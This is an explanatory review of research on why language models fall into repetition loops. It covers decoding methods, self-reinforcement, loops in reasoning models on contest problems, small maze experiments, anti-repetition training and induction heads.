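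Proponents suggest that loops begin with a misstep, a token that makes the text slightly too repetitive. Another repeat then becomes a better guess, which makes the text more repetitive still. Most missteps leave a model with confusing text and no obvious way to continue, but after a repetitive one, the obvious continuation keeps the text just as strange. Greedy decoding worsens the problem because after two repeats the copy has a probability of 0.49, which is probably higher than that of any single alternative.

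In an online discussion of this idea, a critic asked why larger models had not solved the problem. A better model should make fewer missteps, but the critic saw little improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and suspected that top-p sampling was hiding how often loops still occurred. The reply was that scale should make the first misstep rarer without changing how a model responds to text that already repeats, because expecting another copy is then correct. Neither side had systematic measurements, but the reply is testable. If it is right, larger models should enter loops less often but be just as likely to continue a loop that someone else has started.

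The critic also objected that Image GPT, an OpenAI model, doesn't seem to get stuck in loops. It generates pictures piece by piece, much as GPT-2 generates text, but the critic had looked at hundreds of its pictures without seeing one get stuck. The proponent had no explanation. Repetition in a picture may look normal, as in a patch of clear sky, and the critic conceded that some of it might be invisible to the eye. But nothing in the Bayesian argument is specific to words, so if image models really don't get stuck in loops, the argument needs an extra premise about text.

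### Words that many others lead into

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, trace loops to a property of language itself. Some words, which they call high-inflow words, tend to follow many different words, so a text keeps returning to them.

Their analysis begins with a model that predicts each word from only the previous one. Suppose "the" is the most probable successor of 30 percent of words. Greedy decoding then reaches "the" after about three words on average and returns to it after about three more. Because each choice depends only on the previous word, the same words follow "the" each time, so the text is in a loop once "the" comes back.

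To measure this tendency, Fu and colleagues define an average repetition probability,

R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ, summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Here B is a table of the probabilities that one word follows another, leaving out the end of the text, and ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The diagonal of B²ᵏ holds each word's probability of appearing again after 2k steps, enough for two rounds of a k-word loop. The sum of that diagonal is written tr, and the division adjusts for the number of possible paths. Under greedy decoding, each word has exactly one successor, so ζn is 1 and R can become infinite.

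Fu and colleagues then show that an upper bound on R rises with inflow. They conclude that high-inflow words cause repetition, rather than frequent words as such. A higher upper bound does not prove that repetition itself increases, so their conclusion depends partly on experiments. They merged common pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens, which reduces inflow, and trained a language model on the result. The table gives the share of each generated text made up of repeated snippets, and the text's perplexity (a measure of how unlikely it is according to the model) divided by that of real text.

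| Method | Repeated share of text | Perplexity relative to real text |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 92% | 0.15 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 16% | 7.32 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.9, with adjusted temperature | 37% | 1.02 |
| Merged pairs | 29% | 1.01 |

Merging pairs reduced repetition compared with top-p sampling at about the same perplexity. But Fu and colleagues' sample text for this method still contains four slightly different versions of the claim that a battalion was involved in Operation Iraqi Freedom in 1971. Merging removed short cycles such as "the 1st Battalion, the 1st Battalion" but didn't stop the model from reusing a whole sentence.

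The theory also has trouble with models that use more than the previous word to predict the next. To cover these models, Fu and colleagues assume that the rest of the context changes the one-word probabilities by small random amounts that average out to zero. But self-reinforcement changes them by large, systematic amounts. In the Bayesian example, three copies raise the probability of another from 0.001 to 0.989. High-inflow words can explain why a text often returns to the same word, but a model whose context includes what followed that word last time could still continue differently.

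More generally, greedy decoding must eventually cycle for any finite context length, unless the text ends first. If the model sees only the last k tokens and its vocabulary has V tokens, there are Vᵏ possible full contexts, so one must recur within Vᵏ steps after the context fills up. Greedy decoding always picks the same next token in the same context, so once a context recurs, everything after it recurs too.

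With a one-word memory and a vocabulary of 50,000, a model must repeat a context within 50,000 steps. With a 1,024-token context window, as in GPT-2, the limit is about 10⁴⁸⁰⁰ steps. If the next token for each context were chosen at random and then fixed, the first recurrence would still typically take around 10²⁴⁰⁰ steps. Yet GPT-2 began to repeat itself after one sentence about walking the dog. The whole text still fit in the context window and grew with every token, so no context had recurred. The proof is correct, but it doesn't explain loops that start this early.

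Sampling is not guaranteed to enter a cycle, because it can choose a different token when a context recurs. *All Repetition and No Creativity Makes GenAI a Dull Boy* (Sima, Papagiannis et al., 2026) estimates how long a string should take to recur. For a random process with stable long-run statistics, the average wait is one divided by the string's probability. A typical string of n tokens has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿᴴ, where H is the entropy per token, so the wait is about 2ⁿᴴ tokens. A ten-token phrase should therefore recur after about a billion tokens if the entropy is 3 bits per token, but after about 32 tokens if it is half a bit.

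The size of that difference shows why low-entropy sampling repeats itself so readily. But the estimate requires stable statistics, and Meister and colleagues point out that language models aren't guaranteed to have them. The formula also treats the entropy as given, so researchers can't use it to determine whether low entropy led to the repetition or the repetition lowered the entropy, as happens in the Bayesian account.

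### Where the maximizing happens

Combining the Bayesian example with a search produces behavior that looks a lot like steering. Suppose the most probable new sentence always has a probability of 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004. A program that picks the likeliest sentence at each step never starts a loop, because a copy has a probability of only 0.001. A search program instead compares whole continuations, one of new sentences and the other of copies.

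| Sentences added | Total surprisal, new sentences | Total surprisal, copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 bits | 10 bits |
| 2 | 16 bits | 19 bits |
| 3 | 24 bits | 20 bits |
| 10 | 80 bits | 20 bits |

A search over ten sentences selects the loop because it is 60 bits better at the end, even though it is 3 bits worse after two sentences. Beam search would also select the loop if the copies stayed among its candidates for the first two sentences. A participant in the online discussion suggested that a search for the most probable whole output should avoid the initial misstep. In this example, it does so only when the output is one or two sentences long.

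The search does give up a likely choice now for an easier sequence later. But the program that compares the totals makes this trade, not the model, which only supplies the probabilities. In this example, those probabilities exactly match the training data, in which one text in a million is a loop. If the developer replaces the search with sampling at temperature 1, the same model produces loops only once in a million texts.

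Welleck and colleagues also describe decoding programs that look ahead more directly. Some generate several tokens in advance, and others use a second, trained component to predict a property of the finished text, such as its style or correctness. Both kinds then adjust the next-token probabilities accordingly. A developer could choose low future entropy as the property and make the output follow the steering formula exactly. The output would then show steering that is absent from the network's own next-token distributions.

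## Experiments that vary the decoding method and the difficulty of the task

Researchers can test how much the decoding method contributes to loops by changing the method while keeping the model fixed. Holtzman and colleagues did this in 2019 with GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters. They gave it up to 40 tokens from the start of web documents outside its training data and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a continuation as stuck if it ended with at least three copies of the same phrase.

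| Method | Perplexity | Texts stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| 40 most probable tokens only, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a perplexity of 1.5 means an average of about 67 percent per token, and the human figure means about 8 percent. Holtzman and colleagues plotted these probabilities token by token for two continuations of the same opening. Under beam search, GPT-2 repeated a phrase about an overview of computer vision, and the probabilities stayed high throughout. In the human continuation, a review of computer power supplies, they kept rising and falling.

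Beam search has a lower repetition rate than greedy decoding in the table, but Holtzman and colleagues attribute much of the improvement from wider beams to shorter texts. With 64 or more candidates, GPT-2 Large produced no text for the unicorn story. Similarly, the translation that a model rates most probable is often empty.

The row for temperature 1 matters most for the steering hypothesis, because there the decoding program uses the model's own probabilities. Only about 11 of the 5,000 texts got stuck, a slightly lower rate than in human writing. Their perplexity was also nearly twice that of human text, whereas steering should make a model's own text easier for it to predict. Some of that excess arises because sampling sometimes produces odd tokens, which the model then has to build on. This effect could hide a slight preference for predictable text, but it is unlikely to hide a strong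 one.

GPT-2 shows self-reinforcement for phrases of any length, even those that Holtzman and colleagues sampled at random instead of taking from human text. The same model rarely loops at temperature 1, so sampling must seldom produce enough copies of a phrase for the effect to cause a loop.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling as a remedy. It brought perplexity close to the human value and scored best on a measure that combines human ratings with diversity. Plain sampling had already removed the loops, so top-p sampling improved on it by avoiding gibberish. As for the cause, they conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, which keeps human text from staying highly probable for long. They doubted that larger models with the same training objective would solve the problem.

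### Reasoning models on contest problems

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, at least within a model family. They tested nine reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. For every problem, they generated 20 responses at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as looping if it contained at least 20 copies of a 30-token string.

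All nine models looped at low temperature and looped less at higher temperatures. The table shows some of the results at temperature 0 (greedy decoding).

| Model | Responses that loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker-3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker-3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of both OpenThinker-3 models | 4% |

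The main argument rests on the last three rows, where OpenThinker-3 1.5B loops about seven times as often as its teacher, QwQ-32B. If it had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would loop as often as QwQ-32B does, so its probabilities must differ from those in the text it learned from. Pipis and colleagues call such differences errors in learning.

The ranking does not depend much on the cutoff. If the cutoff is 60 copies instead of 20, some of the rates fall and OpenThinker-3 1.5B loops slightly more than the distilled Qwen 32B, but the order within each family stays the same. A much looser rule, which requires only ten copies of a 10-token string, raises QwQ-32B's rate from 4 to 49 percent. However, nearly all the extra cases that Pipis and colleagues inspected were harmless, such as a solution that reuses the same long expression.

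Most models looped more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems in each contest paper by a model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared the five hardest with the five easiest. OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped in 51 percent of its responses to the hard problems and 13 percent of its responses to the easy ones.

Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they reached the limit. Since they solved easy problems more often, they had more chances to loop this way. Failure to learn when to stop is a simpler explanation than a preference for predictable text, because a model with that preference could have removed all uncertainty by ending its response after the answer.

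The later paper *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026), however, found no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation. It tested models on 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. Among the distilled Qwen models, the larger ones did loop less, on 62 percent of tasks at 7B, 56 percent at 14B and 50 percent at 32B. But the three Qwen3 models, at 8B, 14B and 32B, all looped on 27 to 31 percent of tasks, and one distilled 8B model looped on only 15 percent. Size therefore seems to matter within some families, but differences in training between families can matter more.

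Duan and colleagues also found that loops of digits occur in all kinds of models, while loops of sentences are common mainly in reasoning models. Qwen3-8B, for instance, repeats sentences on about 10 percent of the tasks, compared with under 2 percent for its base model. Pipis and colleagues found a similar gap on AIME, where the ordinary Qwen and Phi-4 assistants looped much less than the reasoning models built on them. This fits their point about the backtracking in the chains of thought that reasoning models learn from.

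### Continuing the same text with another model

A loop could persist because of the text already written or because of the model continuing it. Pipis and colleagues separated the two by cutting off responses from OpenThinker-3 1.5B and having both that model and QwQ-32B continue from the same point. On a problem about pairing letters, QwQ-32B made progress from just before the final loop, while all five greedy continuations from OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped again. Some of QwQ-32B's continuations still missed a case and gave the wrong answer.

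They then sampled 50 continuations from each model and asked GPT-5 to judge which ones made progress. They did the same at two points in the problem about divisibility by 22, first where the student reached a contradiction and later where it was repeating the same few sums.

| Where the continuation starts | Temperature | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing letters, before the final loop | 0.7 | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
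| | 1.0 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Divisibility, at the contradiction | 0.7 | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| | 1.0 | 21 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Divisibility, at the repeated sums | 0.7 | 10 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| | 1.0 | 27 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

At the first two points, the text alone did not force a loop, because a better predictor got out of it. At the repeated sums, however, QwQ-32B also got stuck in all its continuations under greedy decoding. By then the student had repeated the same mistaken argument several times, and Pipis and colleagues suspect that so much confused text made the teacher more likely to continue in the same way. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, with the text mattering more as the repetition builds up.

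### How an easy step becomes the most probable one

Pipis and colleagues propose a mechanism that needs no preference for easy text. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training text takes an easy step, such as restating a known fact, with probability p. Otherwise it takes the correct next step, which is one of n possibilities depending on the context. A weak learner cannot tell which of the n steps is right in which context, so it must use the same probabilities everywhere. If it gives the easy step probability q₀ and the others q₁ to qₙ, its average loss is

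−p log q₀ − (1 − p) × (1/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ).

This loss is lowest when q₀ = p and each of the other steps has probability (1 − p)/n. The learner then gives the easy step exactly the right probability. The total probability it gives the other steps is also right, but it has to divide that total among n candidates.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the correct step gets a probability of 0.14 and the easy step gets 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore selects the easy step, even though the correct step occurs 70 percent of the time in the training text. If the easy step leads back to the same decision, greedy decoding selects it again. With only two candidates, the correct step would get 0.35, and greedy decoding would select one of the two. Greedy decoding selects the easy step when n exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is about 2.3 here.

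In this example, lowering the temperature makes the learner take the easy step more often. At temperature 1, it takes that step 30 percent of the time, as in the training text. At 0.5, squaring and rescaling the probabilities raises this to 48 percent, and greedy decoding raises it to 100 percent.

Pipis and colleagues call this mechanism "risk aversion". It occurs when a learner spreads probability over alternatives it cannot distinguish. Someone averse to risk would give the safe option extra weight, but this learner's probability for the easy step matches the training text. A model that steered toward predictable text would raise that probability above p if the step made later text easier to predict. The name "risk aversion" therefore suggests an attitude that the learner does not have, as does their lay summary for the ICML conference, in which models "default to an easy repetitive action".

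### A maze with one hard choice

To test the mechanism, Pipis and colleagues trained small networks on a task adapted from Bachmann and Nagarajan. A start node leads to a root, which has five branches of equal length, and the goal is at the end of one branch. The network receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the connections, and has to write a walk that reaches the goal. In the training walks, each step moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

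Jumping back to the start is easy to learn because the start is given in the input. The steps after the root are also easy because each node has only one way forward. Choosing a branch at the root is hard because the network has to trace the right one back from the goal.

A network with 85 million parameters behaved much as the mechanism predicts. On graphs with long branches, the network often went back and forth between the start and the root under greedy decoding. It reached the goal in only 5.5 percent of cases, compared with the 20 percent expected from picking a branch at random. Higher temperatures reduced the looping but raised accuracy only to about chance. On graphs with shorter branches, the same network learned which branch to choose at the root, did not loop under greedy decoding and was nearly always right.

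Smaller networks looped even with short branches. Under greedy decoding, a two-layer network returned from the root to the start about 10 times per walk and a one-layer network about 53 times, while the twelve-layer network never did. Difficulty can therefore come from the task or from the network's limited capacity.

When the maze has long branches, the expected future entropy for an ideal predictor of the training walks is about 10 nats after a jump back to the start, because the walk has to pass the root again, and about 8 nats after the correct step from the root. Steering toward low future entropy would therefore favor going forward, so the loops in this experiment must have another cause.

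The simple account explains less well why the small networks overestimated the probability of jumping back, which is truly 0.3. On greedy walks with short branches, the one-layer network gave it an average probability of 0.53, the two-layer network 0.36 and the twelve-layer network 0.29 (counting each walk equally). The large network also overestimated it early in its training on long branches. Pipis and colleagues suggest that networks learn common, simple actions first. Steering doesn't explain this bias either, because jumping back makes the rest of the walk harder to predict.

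Pipis and colleagues retrained the models behind these figures after a reader pointed out an error in how the original experiments handled padding, the filler that makes sequences equal in length. The correction changed some details of the synthetic results but not the main conclusions, and did not affect the tests on AIME problems.

### Repeating the same mistake

Pipis and colleagues used maze walks to reproduce the repeated error in the divisibility problem. Each walk follows a randomly chosen branch to its end and returns to the start if the goal isn't there. An ideal learner gives each branch a probability of 0.2 at every visit to the start.

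The trained network gave each branch a probability close to 0.2, but its small errors persisted from one visit to the next. The same branch had the highest probability in 80 percent of pairs of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding therefore kept entering the same branch. It entered the most visited branch almost 12 times on average and reached the goal only 44 percent of the time. At the positive temperatures that Pipis and colleagues tested, the figures were about 2 visits and 99 percent, because a little randomness is enough to overcome a small error.

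Some of the error must come from the network itself, because self-reinforcement does not fully explain the persistence. Each visit to a branch leaves a record in the context, which could reinforce that choice, but the second-ranked option also stayed the same in 60 percent of cases, even though greedy decoding never selects it. The greedy loops disappeared when the training walks slightly favored branches they had not yet visited.

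A network can even assign a branch a higher probability because that branch has already failed. In a version of the task with ten branches, the training walks took the correct branch with probability 0.5 and four of the wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. Once the walk has visited one of those four, a weak learner can identify it and assign it its true probability of 0.125. If the learner cannot distinguish the other nine, it divides the remaining 0.875 equally among them, giving each about 0.097. The branch that just failed is then the most probable choice. Pipis and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the strong looping they saw in that version.

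In real loops, a repeated step becomes more probable over time, which neither mechanism requires. After OpenThinker-3 1.5B entered its final loop on the two AIME problems, the highest next-token probability climbed toward one. Pipis and colleagues produced the same rise in the maze by making one training walk in a thousand an endless trip between the start and the root. The probability of jumping back then rose from about 0.3 toward one as a loop continued, whereas without these walks in the training data it stayed roughly constant or fell. This matches the Bayesian account of self-reinforcement, in which a model that has seen a few endless loops learns to recognize another.

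### Repetition and invented facts

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) made the task difficult by asking models for more facts than exist. One prompt begins a list of the 25 colors in the Olympic rings, which have only five colors. Once the true answers run out, a model can repeat an item, invent one or stop. Their main tests used greedy decoding on 95 such questions with several model families, including Pythia, a set of base models of different sizes trained on the same data.

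The smaller Pythia models mostly repeated items, while the larger ones gave more correct answers but also invented more items. Training had a similar effect. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mostly repeated facts after its first few billion tokens and invented more of them later. When the prompt didn't demand 25 items, repeated items per list still fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as the Pythia models got larger, and invented items rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Instruction tuning generally had a similar effect. Ivgi and colleagues call repetition, degenerate text and invented facts "fallback behaviors", ordered from simplest to most complex, and say they emerge unintentionally when a model lacks knowledge.

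Within a list, correct items usually came first, then invented ones, then repeats. Part of this order follows from the scoring, since an item can only count as a repeat if it has appeared before. The comparison between models does not have this problem, because every model answers the same questions.

An invented name is usually harder to predict than a repeated one, so the Pythia models' errors became less predictable as the models became better predictors. One would not expect this if the ability to steer toward predictable text grew with skill at prediction. Raising the temperature also replaced some repeats with invented facts and reduced the number of correct facts. A user who sees fewer loops may therefore be getting errors that are harder to notice.

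### What it takes to leave a loop

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats leaving a loop like a particle escaping from a well. Suppose the score of the repeated token exceeds that of its closest competitor by Δ. At temperature T, the softmax makes the competitor exp(−Δ/T) times as probable as the repeated token. If there are N chances to leave, one escape becomes likely when N × exp(−Δ/T) is about 1, so the temperature needed is roughly

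T = Δ / log N.

With a gap of 5, this gives a temperature of about 0.94 for a text of 200 tokens but only 0.49 for one of 30,000. A reasoning model with a long output limit therefore has many more chances to leave a loop than GPT-2 had in 200 tokens. This calculation keeps the gap fixed, but in GPT-2 and Pythia, Farid measured a gap that grew as the loop continued and then leveled off.

Farid also found that larger models need a higher temperature to leave the same kind of loop, and Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less often overall. The Bayesian account predicts that larger models start loops less often but do not leave them more readily. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together their results fit this prediction well.

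*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested four models at very high temperatures of about 2. It reports far fewer repeated responses but lower accuracy in most models. In three of the four, a large share of the answers stayed the same, so the wording changed more than the conclusions did.

Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, show that the rule for which tokens can be sampled matters greatly at high temperatures but hardly at all at temperature 1. Between temperatures 1 and 2, the typical number of candidates under top-p sampling grew from 2 to about 90,000, and the text became incoherent. A rule whose candidate set does not grow with temperature avoided this. When Roush and colleagues forced ten models to write 16,000 tokens of fiction at temperature 1, quality fell from about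 5 out of 10 to about 2.5 under every rule that discarded unlikely tokens, so those rules cannot be the whole reason that long texts get worse.

### Temperature and disturbance as tests of steering

A model that steers toward predictable text should still do so at temperature 1. Holtzman and colleagues' counts showed no sign of this in GPT-2, and the reasoning models largely stopped looping at higher temperatures. The second result is a less direct test because Pipis and colleagues kept each model's default settings for discarding unlikely tokens, so even at temperature 1 the output did not always follow the model's probabilities. But Duan and colleagues found that loops of digits persisted at temperature 1. Self-reinforcement could sustain those loops, and some of the repetition in long division may be correct, since a fraction's decimals either end or eventually repeat.

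A high temperature can also hide steering. If a model's distribution is proportional to p × exp(−β × H), decoding at temperature T makes it proportional to p^(1/T) × exp(−β × H/T). Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 therefore halves the effect of β, so the disappearance of loops above temperature 1 would be little evidence of whether the model has a weak tendency to steer.

Counting loops would miss such a tendency even at temperature 1. Suppose a stock phrase has a probability of 0.4 in human writing and leaves 8 nats less future entropy than the alternative. With β = 0.01, steering would raise its probability to about 0.42. A researcher would need a few thousand continuations of the same text to detect the difference, and none of these experiments compared a model's choices with human ones in that way.

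Raising the temperature also solves only part of the problem. Even when they hardly looped, the OpenThinker-3 models wrote longer responses than QwQ-32B. In a version of the maze where the training walks sometimes tried wrong branches, the network's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for an ideal learner. Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap because the model still gives the correct step too little probability and needs more attempts to find it. The extra length is poor evidence that the model steers toward predictable text, because ending a response early would reduce future entropy more.

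There is less evidence about what happens when a loop is disturbed. None of these researchers interrupted a loop with an unrelated sentence or banned the repeated phrase to see what would replace it. The closest case is the divisibility problem, where Pipis and colleagues restarted OpenThinker-3 1.5B at the contradiction. It repeated its mistake two or three more times, identified it, began a new approach and then got stuck in another loop. A model that steers toward repetition might well return to it in this way. But the new approach also contained another step that was difficult for the student, and the teacher got stuck at a similar place in the original response.

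## Experiments that feed models repeated text and examine their internals

In an ordinary loop, the model both produces the repeated text and responds to it. Researchers can measure the response separately by putting repeated text into the context themselves.

### How much each copy raises the next

*Learning to Break the Loop* did this with a model of 750 million parameters, trained on about 100 million words of Wikipedia articles. The researchers took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia and from books, and made another 1,000 by stringing together random words. They repeated each sentence 100 times, fed the result to the model and calculated three measures for every copy:

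- The average token probability is the mean probability that the model gives to the tokens of that copy.
- The rate of increased probability is the share of tokens that are more probable than they were when the sentence first appeared.
- The winner rate is the share of tokens that are more probable than at first and are also the model's top choice, so that greedy decoding would pick them.

For example, in "I love oranges. I love oranges.", the probability of the second "oranges" counts as increased if it is higher after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. When a sentence had appeared just once before, more than 90 percent of its tokens were more probable, whichever source the sentence came from. All three measures kept rising with further copies until they leveled off.

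Repeating a sentence makes its words more probable even when the sentence is random. In one that began "fría backed rounds Manganiello", the probability of "rounds" rose with almost every repetition. The model is very unlikely to have learned that sequence in training, so it must have been copying the word from the context.

Sentences written by people rose in probability faster, and to a higher ceiling, than random ones when repeated. When the researchers divided the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started higher also showed a stronger effect. *Learning to Break the Loop* doesn't explain why, but part of the reason may be arithmetic. If copying adds a fixed amount to a token's score, enough to multiply its odds by 50, a token that starts at a probability of 0.1 rises to 0.85, while one that starts at 0.001 reaches only about 0.05.

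This helps explain why greedy decoding loops so easily. It builds sentences from the most probable tokens, and such sentences reinforce themselves most. Sampling produces less probable sentences and can depart from the earlier copy at any word. Once it does, the new sentence no longer matches the old one, so the model is less likely to continue copying it.

### Training the effect away

The same researchers then tried to remove self-reinforcement with a training method they call DITTO. They fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps on an equal mix of ordinary text and sentences repeated until they filled the input. For each token of a repeated sentence, the loss was

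−log(1 − |pₙ − λ × pₙ₋₁|),

where pₙ is the token's probability in the nth copy and pₙ₋₁ is its probability in the copy before, which the training program treats as fixed. The loss is zero when pₙ equals λ × pₙ₋₁. The researchers set λ to 0.5, so the model learned to halve the probability with every copy. A token that starts at 0.8 should be down to about 0.0008 ten copies later.

The table compares 100-word continuations of Wikipedia passages under greedy decoding. The last two columns measure how well each model predicts real text.

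| Text | Repeated four-word runs | Repeated sentences | Perplexity | Next-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with ordinary training | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.68 | 39% |
| Model with DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.33 | 42% |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

Human judges preferred the DITTO model's greedy text to the ordinary model's in 84 percent of comparisons. When the researchers fed the DITTO model repeated sentences, the probability of another copy dropped quickly. Most of the repeated sentences in its greedy text disappeared along with self-reinforcement, which is good evidence that self-reinforcement sustains loops under greedy decoding.

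Shorter repetitions were harder to remove. The DITTO model still repeated four-word sequences 20 times as often as people do, and in one sample it wrote twice in a row that the Daily Mail had called for the police to be withdrawn. The training penalized only whole repeated sentences, so the remaining repetition would be expected if the model still copies phrases.

DITTO's effect also depended on the length of the training examples. When the researchers limited the repeated text to 150 tokens, the model's probabilities fell at first but gradually rose again in longer inputs. Unlikelihood training, an alternative, lowers the probability of words that have already appeared. One version reduced repeated sentences to 0.05 percent. But when the researchers fed repeated sentences to models trained this way, the models still became more confident with each copy, which is the response that sustains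 loops.

### People predicting the same repeated text

Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, gave people and GPT-2 Small the same five passages from transcripts of spoken stories. Each passage was roughly 40 to 100 words long and was presented two to four times in a row. One hundred participants saw the words one at a time, for 0.4 seconds each. About every 13 words, the display paused and showed the previous ten words, and participants had ten seconds to type the next one. Participants knew that some of the text would repeat, but not where.

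GPT-2 and people did well on much the same words the first time through a passage. For the passage that Vaidya and colleagues plotted in detail, the correlation between GPT-2's performance and people's was 0.87 the first time, 0.24 the second and 0.05 the third. People improved a little with each presentation, whereas GPT-2 was nearly perfect from the second one on. This explains part of the drop in correlation, because GPT-2's performance then varied little from word to word.

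People and GPT-2 therefore respond to repetition in the same direction, but their memories are very different. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) also identifies memory as a main reason that people and models make different predictions, since a language model can recall exact words from many pages earlier.

The participants were predicting text, though, not writing it. Someone who has read the same story three times may well predict that it will start again, but probably wouldn't choose to write it out a fourth time. A language model uses the same probabilities to predict text and to write it, so if it predicts a fourth copy, it is also likely to write one.

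### Heads that copy

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each of the 12 layers in GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads. When the network processes a token, each head distributes weights that add up to one over that token and the earlier ones, then passes on information from them in proportion to the weights. An induction head puts much of its weight on the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. If "cute" appears again after "cute dog", an induction head puts much of its weight on "dog" and raises the score for "dog" as the next token.

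Vaidya and colleagues examined GPT-2's attention weights as the model processed repeated passages. One passage was 65 words long, so during the second presentation the correct next word was always 64 positions back. Some attention heads put their weight on that position, and during the third presentation they also put some on the position 129 words back. This pattern appeared abruptly in layer 6 and continued through the last layer.

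A rough calculation shows how a head like this could produce self-reinforcement. Suppose it gives each matching position 50 times the weight of any other, the repeated sentence is 20 tokens long, and 100 other tokens come before it. After one copy, the matching position gets 50/(50 + 19 + 100), or 30 percent of the weight. After two copies, the matching positions get 42 percent, after ten copies 63 percent, and after a hundred 71 percent, close to the limit of 72. The tendency to copy grows and then levels off, much like the measured probabilities, even though the calculation considers only the next token.

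Vaidya and colleagues tested whether long-distance copying caused the difference between GPT-2 and people by making the model's attention heads favor recent words. They gave each head's attention weights a bias that faded with distance, as human memory does, and fitted the bias to the human answers for one passage. With the bias in layer 6, the correlation between GPT-2 and people on repeated presentations of the other passages rose by about 0.2. But a bias in any layer helped at least slightly, including layers before the induction heads. They acknowledge that induction heads may not be the only kind of memory involved.

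Training models to predict repetitive text seems to produce induction heads. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports that whether they form depends strongly on how often pairs of words recur in the training text and how reliably the second word follows the first. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* removed this training signal from a model called HAPAX by leaving out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted. HAPAX was 66 percent less accurate than an ordinary model at continuing a repeated string of random tokens, and a second version was 89 percent less accurate. Both versions trained on fixed text, so making their own output easier to predict could not have lowered their loss.

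### Whether the higher probability is an error

*Learning to Break the Loop* suggests that the model has learned a shortcut, since people avoid repeating whole sentences. Only about 0.02 percent of the sentences in its Wikipedia collection are identical to the one before. But the prediction of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" should be judged by how often sentences that begin like the previous one also end like it, not by how often sentences in general repeat.

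Suppose that of 10,000 sentences, two copy the previous sentence exactly, and three others start with the same four words but then diverge. Once those four words have been repeated, the fifth word of the old sentence should get a probability of 0.4, even though exact copies are rare. According to the Bayesian account of loops, the probability of another copy should be even higher after several complete ones.

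The passages in the experiment with people did repeat, so GPT-2's confidence was justified and it predicted the text better than people did. Copying also helps with ordinary text, which reuses names and phrases. When Vaidya and colleagues added their bias to layer 6, GPT-2's perplexity on stories without artificial repetition rose by more than 40 percent. The bias did not target copying alone, so some of that increase may have come from weakening other uses of distant words.

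The DITTO results, by contrast, suggest that the original model copied too readily, because perplexity on real text fell slightly after the model was trained to avoid repeating sentences. But the model had also received extra training on ordinary text, which may explain the drop. Real articles also almost never contain several identical sentences in a row, so perplexity on them hardly tests what a model should predict after such repetition.

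It is therefore reasonable for a model to raise the probability of another copy, but it isn't clear by how much. A researcher could find out by collecting real texts in which a sentence appears two, five or ten times in a row and counting how often another copy follows. None of these experiments did this. The model's probability would be an error only if it were higher than that frequency, and steering would be just one possible cause.

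### Loops that start without copied text

The repetition that researchers induce with repeated text may work differently from the loops that models fall into on their own. Pythia-1.4B, a base model, ends up repeating itself in about 83 percent of cases when prompted with ordinary text from its training data. It also repeats itself when the prompt already contains several copies of a sequence, but such a prompt in effect instructs the model by example to copy.

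When the prompt itself contains repeated text, the model's predictions are uncertain at first and become much more confident around the second copy, when a small number of attention heads become active. These heads specialize gradually during training. In loops that follow ordinary text, the predictions are confident from the first copies, and the activity is spread across many heads, with no identifiable circuit. This kind of repetition appears early in training. The heads also direct disproportionate attention to tokens that carry little information, so the model may be falling back on repetition when it finds nothing relevant in the context.

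The early appearance is modest evidence against steering. A network would need to estimate how uncertain later text will be in order to choose tokens that make it predictable, and that ability would probably develop after basic prediction. The lack of a clear circuit is weaker evidence, because a preference for predictable text could also be spread across many components.

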